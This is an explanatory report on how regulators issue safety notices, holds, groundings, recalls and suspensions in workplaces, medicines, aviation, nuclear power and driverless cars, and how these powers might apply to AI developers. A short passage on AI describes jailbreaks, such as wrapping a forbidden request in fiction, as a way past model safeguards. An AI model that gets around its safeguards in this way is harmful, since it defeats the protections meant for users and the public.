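# Government Safety Notices and Interventions Against AI Developers

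## What a safety notice is and what governments can order

A *safety notice* is a formal written message in which a public authority tells a named firm, or every maker of a product, about a danger or a breach of the law and what the recipient must do about it. Factories, airlines and drug companies have long received such notices. The leading AI developers have now faced government action too. In 2026 the United States took two of Anthropic's AI models offline, and the European Union began to use its enforcement powers under the AI Act. Those powers started on 2 August, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI. It is still unclear which kinds of action governments will take, on what legal basis, and how often.

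A notice is one form of *intervention*, which is any government act directed at a developer to change what it builds, releases or reports. Interventions range from a polite letter to a forced withdrawal, and the first thing to establish about any of them is whether it is an *order* or a *request*. Only an order is legally binding, but refusing a request can still hurt a firm that sells to the government or needs its permission for something else.

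### The measures in order of severity

Seven measures cover most of what a government can do to a firm whose product worries it.

| Measure | Who issues it | Does it bind? | If the firm ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Regulator, ministry or legislature | Only where a statute backs it | With a statute: fine or prosecution. Without one: closer scrutiny |
| Warning | Regulator | No | The regulator moves on to an order |
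| Order to correct | Regulator or inspector | Yes | Fine or prosecution |
| Restriction or suspension | Regulator, inspector or ministry | Yes, often at once | Fine or prosecution |
| Withdrawal or recall | Regulator or ministry; makers often start one themselves | Yes, if an authority orders it | Fine or prosecution; under some laws, seizure of the goods |
| Court injunction | A judge, usually at the authority's request | Yes | Contempt of court, with fines or prison |
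| Fine | Regulator or court | Yes | Recovery through the courts |

Information requests vary the most in legal force. A regulator may write to a company and ask how a product works, and the company may decline to answer. If the regulator has a statutory power to demand answers, the company must answer, and a false answer can be an offence.

Warnings are not legally binding, but they can matter in a later prosecution. *Types of notice*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covers breaches for which a formal notice would be unavailable or useless. The inspector may still remind the firm of its duty to fix the breach, and may add that continued non-compliance will count against it at sentencing if it is prosecuted.

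A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers the units customers already have. A car recall means a trip to the dealer, but for software that runs on the maker's own computers, a withdrawal and a recall are nearly the same, since the maker can cut off everyone's access at once.

To get an injunction, the authority must convince a judge. This takes time, but a firm that disobeys the injunction risks being held in contempt of court. Fines come last in the table because they usually follow when another measure has failed. Suspending a company's main product for a month may cost it far more than a fine, which punishes past conduct and can leave the product on sale.

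Regulators can also accept an *enforceable undertaking*, which is a promise that a firm makes to the regulator, usually in place of a prosecution, and that a court can enforce. WorkSafe New Zealand's *WorkSafe strengthens frontline capability and practical support to make work safer* (2026) reported nine of these for 2025/26, up from three the year before. The firms committed NZ$3.2 million, of which NZ$1.2 million went to victims and the rest to safety work in their industries. A purely voluntary pledge can contain the same promises, but it gives the regulator no undertaking to enforce in court.

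### Britain's improvement and prohibition notices

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is a useful example of the middle of this range because inspectors use it thousands of times a year. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is generally responsible for enforcing the Act, while local authorities, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Office of Rail and Road enforce it in their own fields. An inspector who finds a breach often begins with informal spoken or written advice, according to Exeter City Council's guidance for local businesses, *Enforcing health and safety law*. For stronger action, the Act provides two formal notices.

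An *improvement notice* orders the recipient to correct a breach of health and safety law. An inspector can issue one under section 21 of the Act if they believe that a person is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to continue or repeat the breach. The inspector must name the provision, give reasons and set a deadline. The deadline cannot fall before the time for an appeal has run out, so in practice the recipient gets at least 21 days. HSE also tells inspectors that the notice must have an end point the recipient can reach. It can require a guard on a machine by a certain date, or a system for maintaining the guard, but it cannot require the firm to keep the guard in good condition indefinitely.

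On 12 October 2026, for example, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR) issued an improvement notice to the train operator Thameslink Southern Great Northern (ORR, *Improvement notices 2026*, 2026). The regulator found that the company lacked arrangements to keep overtired drivers from safety-critical work, and gave it 80 days, until 31 December, to comply.

The *prohibition notice*, under section 22, stops an activity. To issue one, an inspector must believe that the activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. HSE stresses that the firm need not have broken any law. The risk need not be imminent either, since Parliament has repealed that requirement. The ban takes effect immediately if the inspector declares this in the notice, and otherwise at the end of a stated period. HSE delays the ban only when a sudden stop would add to the danger, such as when an industrial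 process is unsafe to interrupt halfway. The ban lasts until the recipient has put right the matters the inspector listed.

Inspectors sometimes serve both notices for one situation. If a scaffold is defective, they might serve a prohibition notice to stop people using it and an improvement notice for the poor maintenance behind the defect. *HSE steps up scrutiny of workplace health risks*, by the lawyer Kevin Bridges, describes how HSE served its first prohibition notice on an occupational health provider, a firm that checks workers for signs of illness. HSE had found that the provider's staff were unqualified and unsupervised, and it later served an improvement notice too. The danger came from a failure to detect harm rather than from a hazardous machine.

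The recipient of either notice has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which may cancel, affirm or modify the notice. Under section 24 of the Act, an appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice until the case is over. A prohibition notice stays in force unless the firm asks the tribunal to suspend it and the tribunal agrees.

The difference reflects the harm that delay could do. An improvement notice deals with a breach that the inspector thought could wait some weeks. A prohibition notice is meant to keep people away from a danger while others argue about whether it is real, so automatic suspension would defeat its purpose. Suspension has a drawback even for an improvement notice. HSE's *Notice of appeal* points out that the circumstances behind the notice will persist, possibly beyond the compliance date. On a short construction job, the work may be finished before the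 tribunal sits.

Ignoring either notice is a criminal offence. The Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine, up to two years in prison, or both, according to Local Government Lawyer. HSE can also seek a court order forcing the firm to comply, as the law firm Gateley explains in *Served with a prohibition notice*.

One prohibition notice reached the UK Supreme Court. In April 2013 inspectors visited a North Sea installation run by Chevron and judged that corrosion had made the stairs and gratings leading to the helicopter deck unsafe, so the lead inspector served the notice. Chevron appealed in May, removed the metalwork in July and had it tested. By March 2014 it had an expert report showing that every piece had passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with a fire axe to see how corroded it was. The tribunal concluded that there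 had been no risk of serious injury and cancelled the notice.

The inspector argued that the tribunal should have considered only what he knew, or ought to have known, when he issued the notice. The Court of Appeal in England had taken that view in another case, reasoning that an inspector may rightly act on a danger that later turns out not to exist. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that an appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion, so the tribunal may use evidence that emerged later. The judges added that this was no criticism of the inspector, who often has to decide urgently and with incomplete information. If anything, inspectors could feel freer to act, knowing that a tribunal could correct a mistake.

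That correction may come late. The UK Supreme Court accepted that a prohibition notice can disrupt a business, damage its reputation and hurt its chances of winning contracts. Many firms appeal mainly to keep the notice off HSE's public database. An inspector cannot withdraw a prohibition notice that took effect immediately, even if the firm's evidence fully convinces them; only an appeal can remove it. A firm that disobeys the notice before the appeal is decided commits a crime, even if the tribunal later cancels the notice.

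Even so, such notices are routine. HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) counted over 4,400 in the year to March 2025, including about 3,200 improvement notices and 1,200 prohibitions. HSE completed 246 prosecutions that year, roughly one for every 18 notices. The law firm DAC Beachcroft put the previous year's total at about 7,000 notices. The number rose to over 4,800 in HSE's newest annual report, with 265 prosecutions, according to Bridges's November 2026 summary.

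British workplaces probably did not become more than a third safer in one year. Changes in how HSE used its inspectors more plausibly explain most of that fall. New Zealand has less than a tenth of Britain's population, but WorkSafe New Zealand issued 4,595 improvement notices and 1,081 prohibition notices in 2025/26. That is more than HSE's total, although British local authorities issue further notices. The number of notices depends on the regulator's staff, powers and habits as well as on the danger, and any forecast about AI should take this into account.

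### Timing, reach, force and proof

Most safety action comes after a product is in use, but a British inspector can prohibit an activity before it starts if it is likely to go ahead in a way that risks serious injury. This differs from *prior approval*, also called licensing, under which a firm may not release a product until an authority has cleared it. HSE runs both systems. A factory owner can generally switch on a new machine without asking HSE first, while a pesticide maker has to wait for an authorisation. In 2024/25 HSE completed evaluations and authorisations on time for 780 plant protection products and 168 biocides.

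The choice between these systems largely determines who has to prove what. Under prior approval, the maker has to show that the product is safe enough, and the product stays off the market if the evidence is weak. Where firms may sell first, the product stays on sale unless the authority can show a danger or a breach. The prohibition notice falls between the two. The inspector's reasonable opinion is enough to stop the work, and the firm then has the strongest reason to produce evidence, as Chevron did. This matters a great deal for AI because the evidence is often weak. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, reported that new AI capabilities are unpredictable and that researchers do not understand well enough how the models work.

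Safety measures also differ in how many parties they bind. Each British notice goes to one recipient, who can even be an employee following instructions, while other measures bind every maker of a product. An order to a single firm is quick and can rest on the facts of that firm's product, but it looks arbitrary if a competitor keeps selling something very similar. General rules avoid this problem but usually take longer, because governments tend to consult before making them.

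An official notice can look binding without being so. HSE cannot enforce improvement or prohibition notices against the Crown, which includes government departments, so it serves them with *Crown notices* instead. Inspectors follow the same procedures and allow the same 21 days for improvements, and HSE publishes the results, but the notices have no legal force. A department that disagrees can take the matter to the inspector's line manager and finally to HSE's chief executive.

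### What is different about AI models

Stairs and scaffolds stay where they are. AI models do not always, and a few of their properties decide which measures can work.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year will soon stop qualifying. The term also has no agreed boundary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" to include leading specialised models and the systems that companies build on top of them. A legislature that wants to regulate frontier AI therefore has to choose a definition and keep updating it.

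Training produces a set of *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds the weights can run a copy. Many developers keep them on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, so a suspension order works rather like turning off a service. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone may download, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can then run and modify it without restriction. A government can order the developer to stop offering the download, but it cannot retrieve existing copies. These models therefore cannot be recalled in the ordinary sense, and a government that wants to prevent their release has to act beforehand.

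An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It may create files, act on websites or pass work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. It can therefore do damage on the computers of people who never agreed to use it, and the developer may not find out until those people complain.

A *jailbreak* is a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in fiction. heise online reported that safeguards are improving, but that people can still get around them and that open-weight models are particularly susceptible. This makes an order to correct awkward to write. An inspector can see whether a machine's guard is on, but no test can yet show that a general model has no jailbreaks left, so an authority that orders a developer to fix a jailbreak must also decide how much resistance is enough.

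## How accidents gave regulators the power to stop aircraft, medicines and reactors

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors can stop a product within hours, often before anyone has fully explained what went wrong. They gained these powers, or learned to use them, largely through disasters, which tend to influence legislators more than warnings do. Some of the best-documented cases are from the United States.

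### Medicines

In June 1937 a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a drug company in Tennessee, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. It did not test the mixture for toxicity, and the law did not require it to. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*.

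The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to seize a drug for being poisonous. It could seize Massengill's product only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, with help from state and local officials. They checked thousands of sales slips and questioned 200 salesmen, and one inspector found a bottle on a man's grave. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made.

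A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. The deaths led Congress to pass it, according to the FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. From then on, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Thalidomide nearly won approval by that default. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave this sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, Merrell's application went to Frances Kelsey at the FDA. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) notes that the agency then had only seven full-time and four part-time staff to review every new drug. At the end of the 60 days, Kelsey asked for better evidence because Merrell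 had not proved that thalidomide was safe, though she did not initially think it was dangerous. She later rejected a second set of studies as flawed.

Kelsey kept the drug off the market, but Merrell had already given it to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and 17 affected babies were born in the United States, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. In October 1962, Congress unanimously passed amendments that gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a drug. Companies could no longer sell a drug without the FDA's approval, even if the decision took longer than that. They also had to prove that their drugs worked and report serious side effects, and the FDA had to inspect their factories regularly. Some proposals to vet AI models before release are based on this system.

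A company can still begin a drug trial on people without explicit approval if it files an application with the FDA and hears nothing for 30 days. The FDA can stop it by issuing a *clinical hold*, an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one that is under way. Under the federal rules, which eCFR publishes online, the grounds for holding an early trial include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators and misleading information for the doctors involved. The FDA can also impose a hold because the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk, so it does not have to prove that a drug is dangerous. It can hold a later trial if the design clearly cannot meet the study's aims.

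A hold usually proceeds as follows:

1. The FDA tries to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.
2. It issues the order, by telephone if necessary. The company may not enrol new patients, and existing patients must normally stop taking the drug.
3. Within 30 days, the FDA explains its reasons in writing.
4. The company responds to every deficiency that the FDA has listed.
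5. The FDA replies within 30 days of a complete response, and either lifts the hold or keeps it.

If the FDA misses that last deadline, the trial still cannot resume. The company can ask for reconsideration, but the hold stays in place meanwhile, much like a British prohibition notice during an appeal. If every trial of a drug stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. When people face an immediate and substantial danger, the agency can terminate the application at once and offer a hearing afterwards.

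Intellia Therapeutics went through the full process between October 2025 and March 2026. It was testing nex-z, a gene-editing treatment for a disease in which a misshapen protein damages the heart and other organs. A man in his eighties received a dose on 30 September, and blood tests later showed severe liver problems. The FDA paused the trials on 29 October, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA lifts hold on Intellia trial*. AABB's *FDA Places Clinical Hold on Intellia’s Gene Therapy Trials Following Patient Hospitalization* (2025) reports that the order covered two late-stage trials with about 700 participants, and that the company estimated 450 people had already received the treatment.

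The patient died. Beaney (2026) reported in *FDA releases hold on second of Intellia’s ATTR-CM gene therapy trials* that Intellia's chief executive attributed the death to an infection rather than the liver problem. Fierce Biotech's *FDA fully releases clinical hold on Intellia CRISPR gene therapy trials* instead linked it to the raised liver enzymes. The FDA lifted its hold on one trial in January and on the other in March, after Intellia agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely, give doctors guidance on steroids and exclude some high-risk patients from the larger trial. The FDA accepted these precautions even though, as analysts pointed out, nobody yet knew what had caused the liver damage.

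Regulators sometimes halt trials before anyone falls ill. In August 2026 the FDA halted tests of a Regenxbio gene therapy for the second time that year. Scans had shown masses, probably benign, in five patients who had no symptoms and had received the treatment three to six years earlier (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*). Companies may also pause trials before a regulator orders a hold. The partial hold on two of Gilead's cancer trials that autumn began as a voluntary pause (Gibney, 2026, *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials*).

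By July 2025 three people had died, apparently of liver failure, after receiving gene therapies made by Sarepta Therapeutics. That month the FDA ordered a hold on the company's trials for one form of muscular dystrophy and asked it to stop shipping Elevidys, an approved treatment for another form. Sarepta refused the request but gave in within days, citing its need for a good working relationship with the regulator, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. Shipments for patients who could walk resumed before the end of the month. In November the FDA approved a prominent warning about fatal liver injury and limited the treatment to patients who can walk.

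### Aviation

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to write and enforce safety rules. When a design turns out to be unsafe, the FAA's main tool is the *airworthiness directive*, a binding rule for everyone who operates a particular type of aircraft, engine or part. Earlier agencies had also issued such directives.

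Before issuing an airworthiness directive, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final rule that tells operators what to inspect, repair or replace, and by when. An operator can propose another way to reach the same level of safety, but may not fly an aircraft that does not comply. If the danger is urgent, the FAA skips the comments and sends an *emergency airworthiness directive* straight to operators, who must follow it as soon as they receive it. The manufacturer usually designs the repair, but operators are legally responsible for carrying it out.

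The Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to decide when to use these powers. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 with new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, but FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of this until after the first crash, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020). Boeing had also worked for years to avoid mandatory simulator training for pilots switching from the older 737. When the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered simulator sessions in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot told a colleague that he was scrambling to stop this.

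On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS. Just over a week later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive reminding pilots how to respond if the trim system ran out of control, but it did not ground the aircraft.

In December the agency's engineers predicted 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA still let the aircraft fly, because it expected new software by July 2019 and relied on pilots to cope until then. The risk in the meantime may have looked tolerable, because 15 crashes spread evenly over 30 years, for example, would average one every two years, and the early fleet was much smaller than the eventual one. But Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash, bringing the total to 387. In February 2019 FAA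 officials described the Lion Air crash to congressional leaders as a "one-off".

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision by telling Congress that the agency had not known the root cause. He later confirmed in writing that the FAA had known about the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS. The House Transportation Committee concluded that the FAA had knowingly left defective software in service, but it could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate.

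On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the aircraft's two crashes to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, followed by Indonesia. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March. Canada followed on 13 March, and the United States acted a few hours later, after every other major aviation authority.

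Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had recommended grounding the 737 Max immediately because the two crashes looked similar. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but managers never reviewed it because it lacked detailed flight data. These details come from a 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, cited by Wallace in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*. The FAA had received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but it was too coarse to compare with the Lion Air records, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. Sawt Beirut's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reported that FAA officials were frustrated that foreign authorities were acting without data linking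 the crashes. The inspector general found that waiting was consistent with the FAA's usual process, but called that process outdated.

Foreign regulators considered two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months enough reason to ground it before investigating. The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause, and grounded the aircraft only after better satellite data and wreckage from the site provided some.

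The US grounding lasted 20 months. In November 2020 an FAA airworthiness directive set the conditions for flying again. Airlines had to install software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one and limited how often and how strongly MCAS could act. They also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight with each aircraft. Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had fought to avoid. The Senate Commerce Committee found that during this review Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Canada and the European Union did their own checks and did not lift their groundings until January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in 2023.

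The FAA acted much faster in January 2024. On the 5th, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a larger version of the MAX, as the plane climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Flying magazine reported no serious injuries. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 aircraft until operators had inspected them. Flights resumed about three weeks later.

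The FAA probably acted faster because it remembered 2019, but the decision was also easier. Anyone could see that a panel was missing, mechanics could check the same panel on other aircraft, and airlines knew what they had to do to fly again. In 2018 the danger came from how software, a sensor and startled pilots interacted, so the FAA had no equally simple inspection to order.

### Nuclear power

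Nuclear regulators could close plants long before the industry's best-known accidents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an American reactor needs a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can modify, suspend or revoke. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led the NRC to use this power much more. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and nobody died.

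The NRC then acted against reactors that had not had an accident. In May 1979 it issued orders that kept several reactors made by the same manufacturer shut until their owners had improved equipment, procedures and training. It also ordered the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to stay closed, which did not restart until 1985. Other plants had to change their control rooms, operator training and emergency planning.

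An NRC order names the licensee and sets out the facts, the legal basis and the required action. The licensee can demand a hearing, usually within 20 days. If public safety requires it, the NRC can make the order effective immediately, and the licensee must comply while it contests the order.

The NRC can also send a *50.54(f) letter*, named after the paragraph of the regulations that authorises it. The licensee must answer in writing and under oath, so that the NRC can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The letter is formally only a request for information, but the NRC can use it to make the owner explain why the plant should be allowed to keep running.

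The NRC used both tools after a tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. A year later it issued three orders. Every American plant had to prepare portable equipment to keep its reactors cool during a long power failure and install better water-level gauges in its spent fuel pools. Reactors with containment designs similar to Fukushima's also needed reliable vents. On the same day, the NRC told all plants in a 50.54(f) letter to reassess their earthquake and flood risks with current methods. It saw no imminent danger, so the plants kept running and had until the end of 2016 to complete most of the work.

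That leniency can go wrong, as it did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC asked plant owners about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, but the owner objected and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

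### What a new regulator would lack

These agencies can act quickly because they set up the systems they need long before each emergency. The most important is the licence or approval. Drug trials, airliners and reactors all need a regulator's permission, so the regulator can stop them by suspending or withdrawing it. An agency without a licensing system has to find another legal basis for stopping a product, and the company may challenge that basis in court.

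These regulators also have staff who know the industry and are allowed inside its facilities. The NRC stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and the FDA inspects drug factories. In 1937 the FDA's legal powers were very weak, but its field staff still recovered nearly all of the poison.

Regulators learn of problems through mandatory reports. A company running a drug trial must generally tell the FDA within 15 days of determining that a serious and unexpected reaction is reportable, and within seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators have similar duties. Without such reports, a regulator depends on the company's goodwill or on outsiders such as journalists and customers, as the FDA did when a New York doctor told it about the elixir.

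Finally, they have established ways to measure danger. Doctors grade liver injury on a common scale, and Intellia's trial plan already specified what result would trigger a pause. Engineers can calculate how long a cracked part is likely to last. Such methods are much less developed for AI models.

Even mature agencies have gaps. The FAA had gone over a decade without updating its main guidance on assessing risk after accidents, and it lacked good data on how pilots react to unusual failures. Flying reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general later judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's 737 and 787 production "not effective". The FAA also relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. A new AI regulator would probably depend similarly on developers' knowledge, at least at first.

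### The cost of caution

A regulator that stops a useful product can also cause deaths, but these are harder to see. A patient who dies waiting for a good drug to be approved rarely appears in the news. The public blames officials more readily for allowing a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, which gives officials a reason to be too cautious.

The best-known evidence concerns the 1962 drug amendments. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Critics replied that the decline began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. The amendments probably caused part of the decline, but how much remains disputed.

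A later change provides clearer evidence about the harm from slow reviews. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which made its decisions considerably faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This supports faster decisions by a well-staffed agency, but it does not show that patients would be better off if drugs could be sold without prior approval.

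A single clinical hold may do little harm. Analysts expected the Intellia hold to disrupt the trials' schedule only minimally. But even a few months' delay can matter for children with a disease that gets steadily worse, such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

Nuclear shutdowns can also cause harm. After Fukushima, Japan gradually took all its reactors offline and burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people used less heating as a result, which led to about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014, more than they attributed to the accident itself. The estimate depends on how strongly prices affected heating and how strongly cold affected mortality, and it leaves out any accidents that the shutdown prevented.

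The FAA weighed this kind of trade-off explicitly in 2005, when it decided not to require child safety seats for passengers under two. Parents would have had to buy an extra ticket, and the agency expected some families to drive instead, causing more deaths on the roads than the seats would prevent in the air.

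## Orders on software, cars and research before harm was proved

American carmakers can sell a new model without prior approval if they certify that it meets federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects once people are driving it. NHTSA therefore has no approval to suspend, unlike the regulators of drugs, airliners and reactors. When companies began testing driving software on public roads, the agency also had no standards for how that software should drive. Its experience is a close precedent for AI because most AI developers also release products without prior approval. Biology is another precedent, because scientists and their funders have halted experiments over dangers that had not yet hurt anyone.

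### Compulsory crash reports

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving (*Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2021). According to Inside Global Tech (2021), the order had 108 recipients, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and AI companies. NHTSA did not need new legislation, because existing law lets it require anyone to file reports or answer questions.

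The order covers both systems that do all the driving and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave one out because the software handed back control at the last moment. Companies must also report crashes they know of only from a lawsuit or the news, even if they have not verified them.

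NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the companies it covers five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an air bag. A late or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. According to *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), NHTSA's request to extend the scheme for three more years, this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. The agency estimates that the industry now spends 19,208 hours a year on these reports, roughly the working time of ten people. The reports give NHTSA information that its older early-warning system did not provide. Reports under that system came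 only quarterly, did not identify automated vehicles, and left out deaths unless someone had alleged a defect.

### Recall by software update

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas that were using Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. The suspected defect was that the cars did too little to keep drivers paying attention. After two years of questions and meetings, NHTSA told Tesla that it expected a voluntary recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a recall on 5 December 2023 to resolve the investigation. NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first make a formal finding and may have to defend it in court, so it usually negotiates.

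The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla planned to begin sending them new software over the internet within about a week. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks and locked out drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Remote updates make repairs much faster, but they do not shorten the time a regulator and a company take to agree that a repair is needed. The investigation in this case had taken 28 months.

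A quick repair does not always work. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry because updated Teslas were still crashing and drivers could reverse part of the remedy. AI developers can update the models they host just as quickly, but a regulator would still have to check whether the change had reduced misuse.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

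An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for Cruise and General Motors found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day (Cruise, 2024). Executives were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed the taxi for the initial collision. The staff who briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, and did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the dragging in the video. NHTSA received a copy within hours, but the DMV did not.

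California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a harsher account. According to the DMV, the video ended when the taxi first stopped, and officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise supplied the full video on 13 October, after the DMV asked for it. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video at the first meeting, but the firm interviewed no regulators, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

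On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspensions would stay in force meanwhile. The DMV stopped the commercial service on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In the companion order on testing, California DMV (2023) also treated the omission as a danger to the public because it hindered the department's assessment of the cars.

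The timing also suggests that the omission mattered. Cruise kept its permits for three weeks after the collision. On 16 October state officials accused the company of misleading them, and the suspension followed eight days later. Quinn Emanuel called it a "self-inflicted wound". The DMV could have suspended the permits on safety grounds alone, and might have done so sooner if Cruise had described the dragging at once. But Cruise would then have had a better chance of negotiating a smaller restriction.

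NHTSA opened its own investigation on 16 October, partly because of compulsory crash reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, such a collision could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles, Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported. Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total, so road testing could easily have missed the fault.

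Three penalties followed in 2024:

- The state utilities commission, which also regulated Cruise's taxi service, imposed $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) explained that this was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, which a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission asked it to justify.
- NHTSA's *Consent Order* imposed $1.5 million because two crash reports had omitted the dragging. Cruise also had to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years.
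- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with filing a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. Cruise admitted this and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators.

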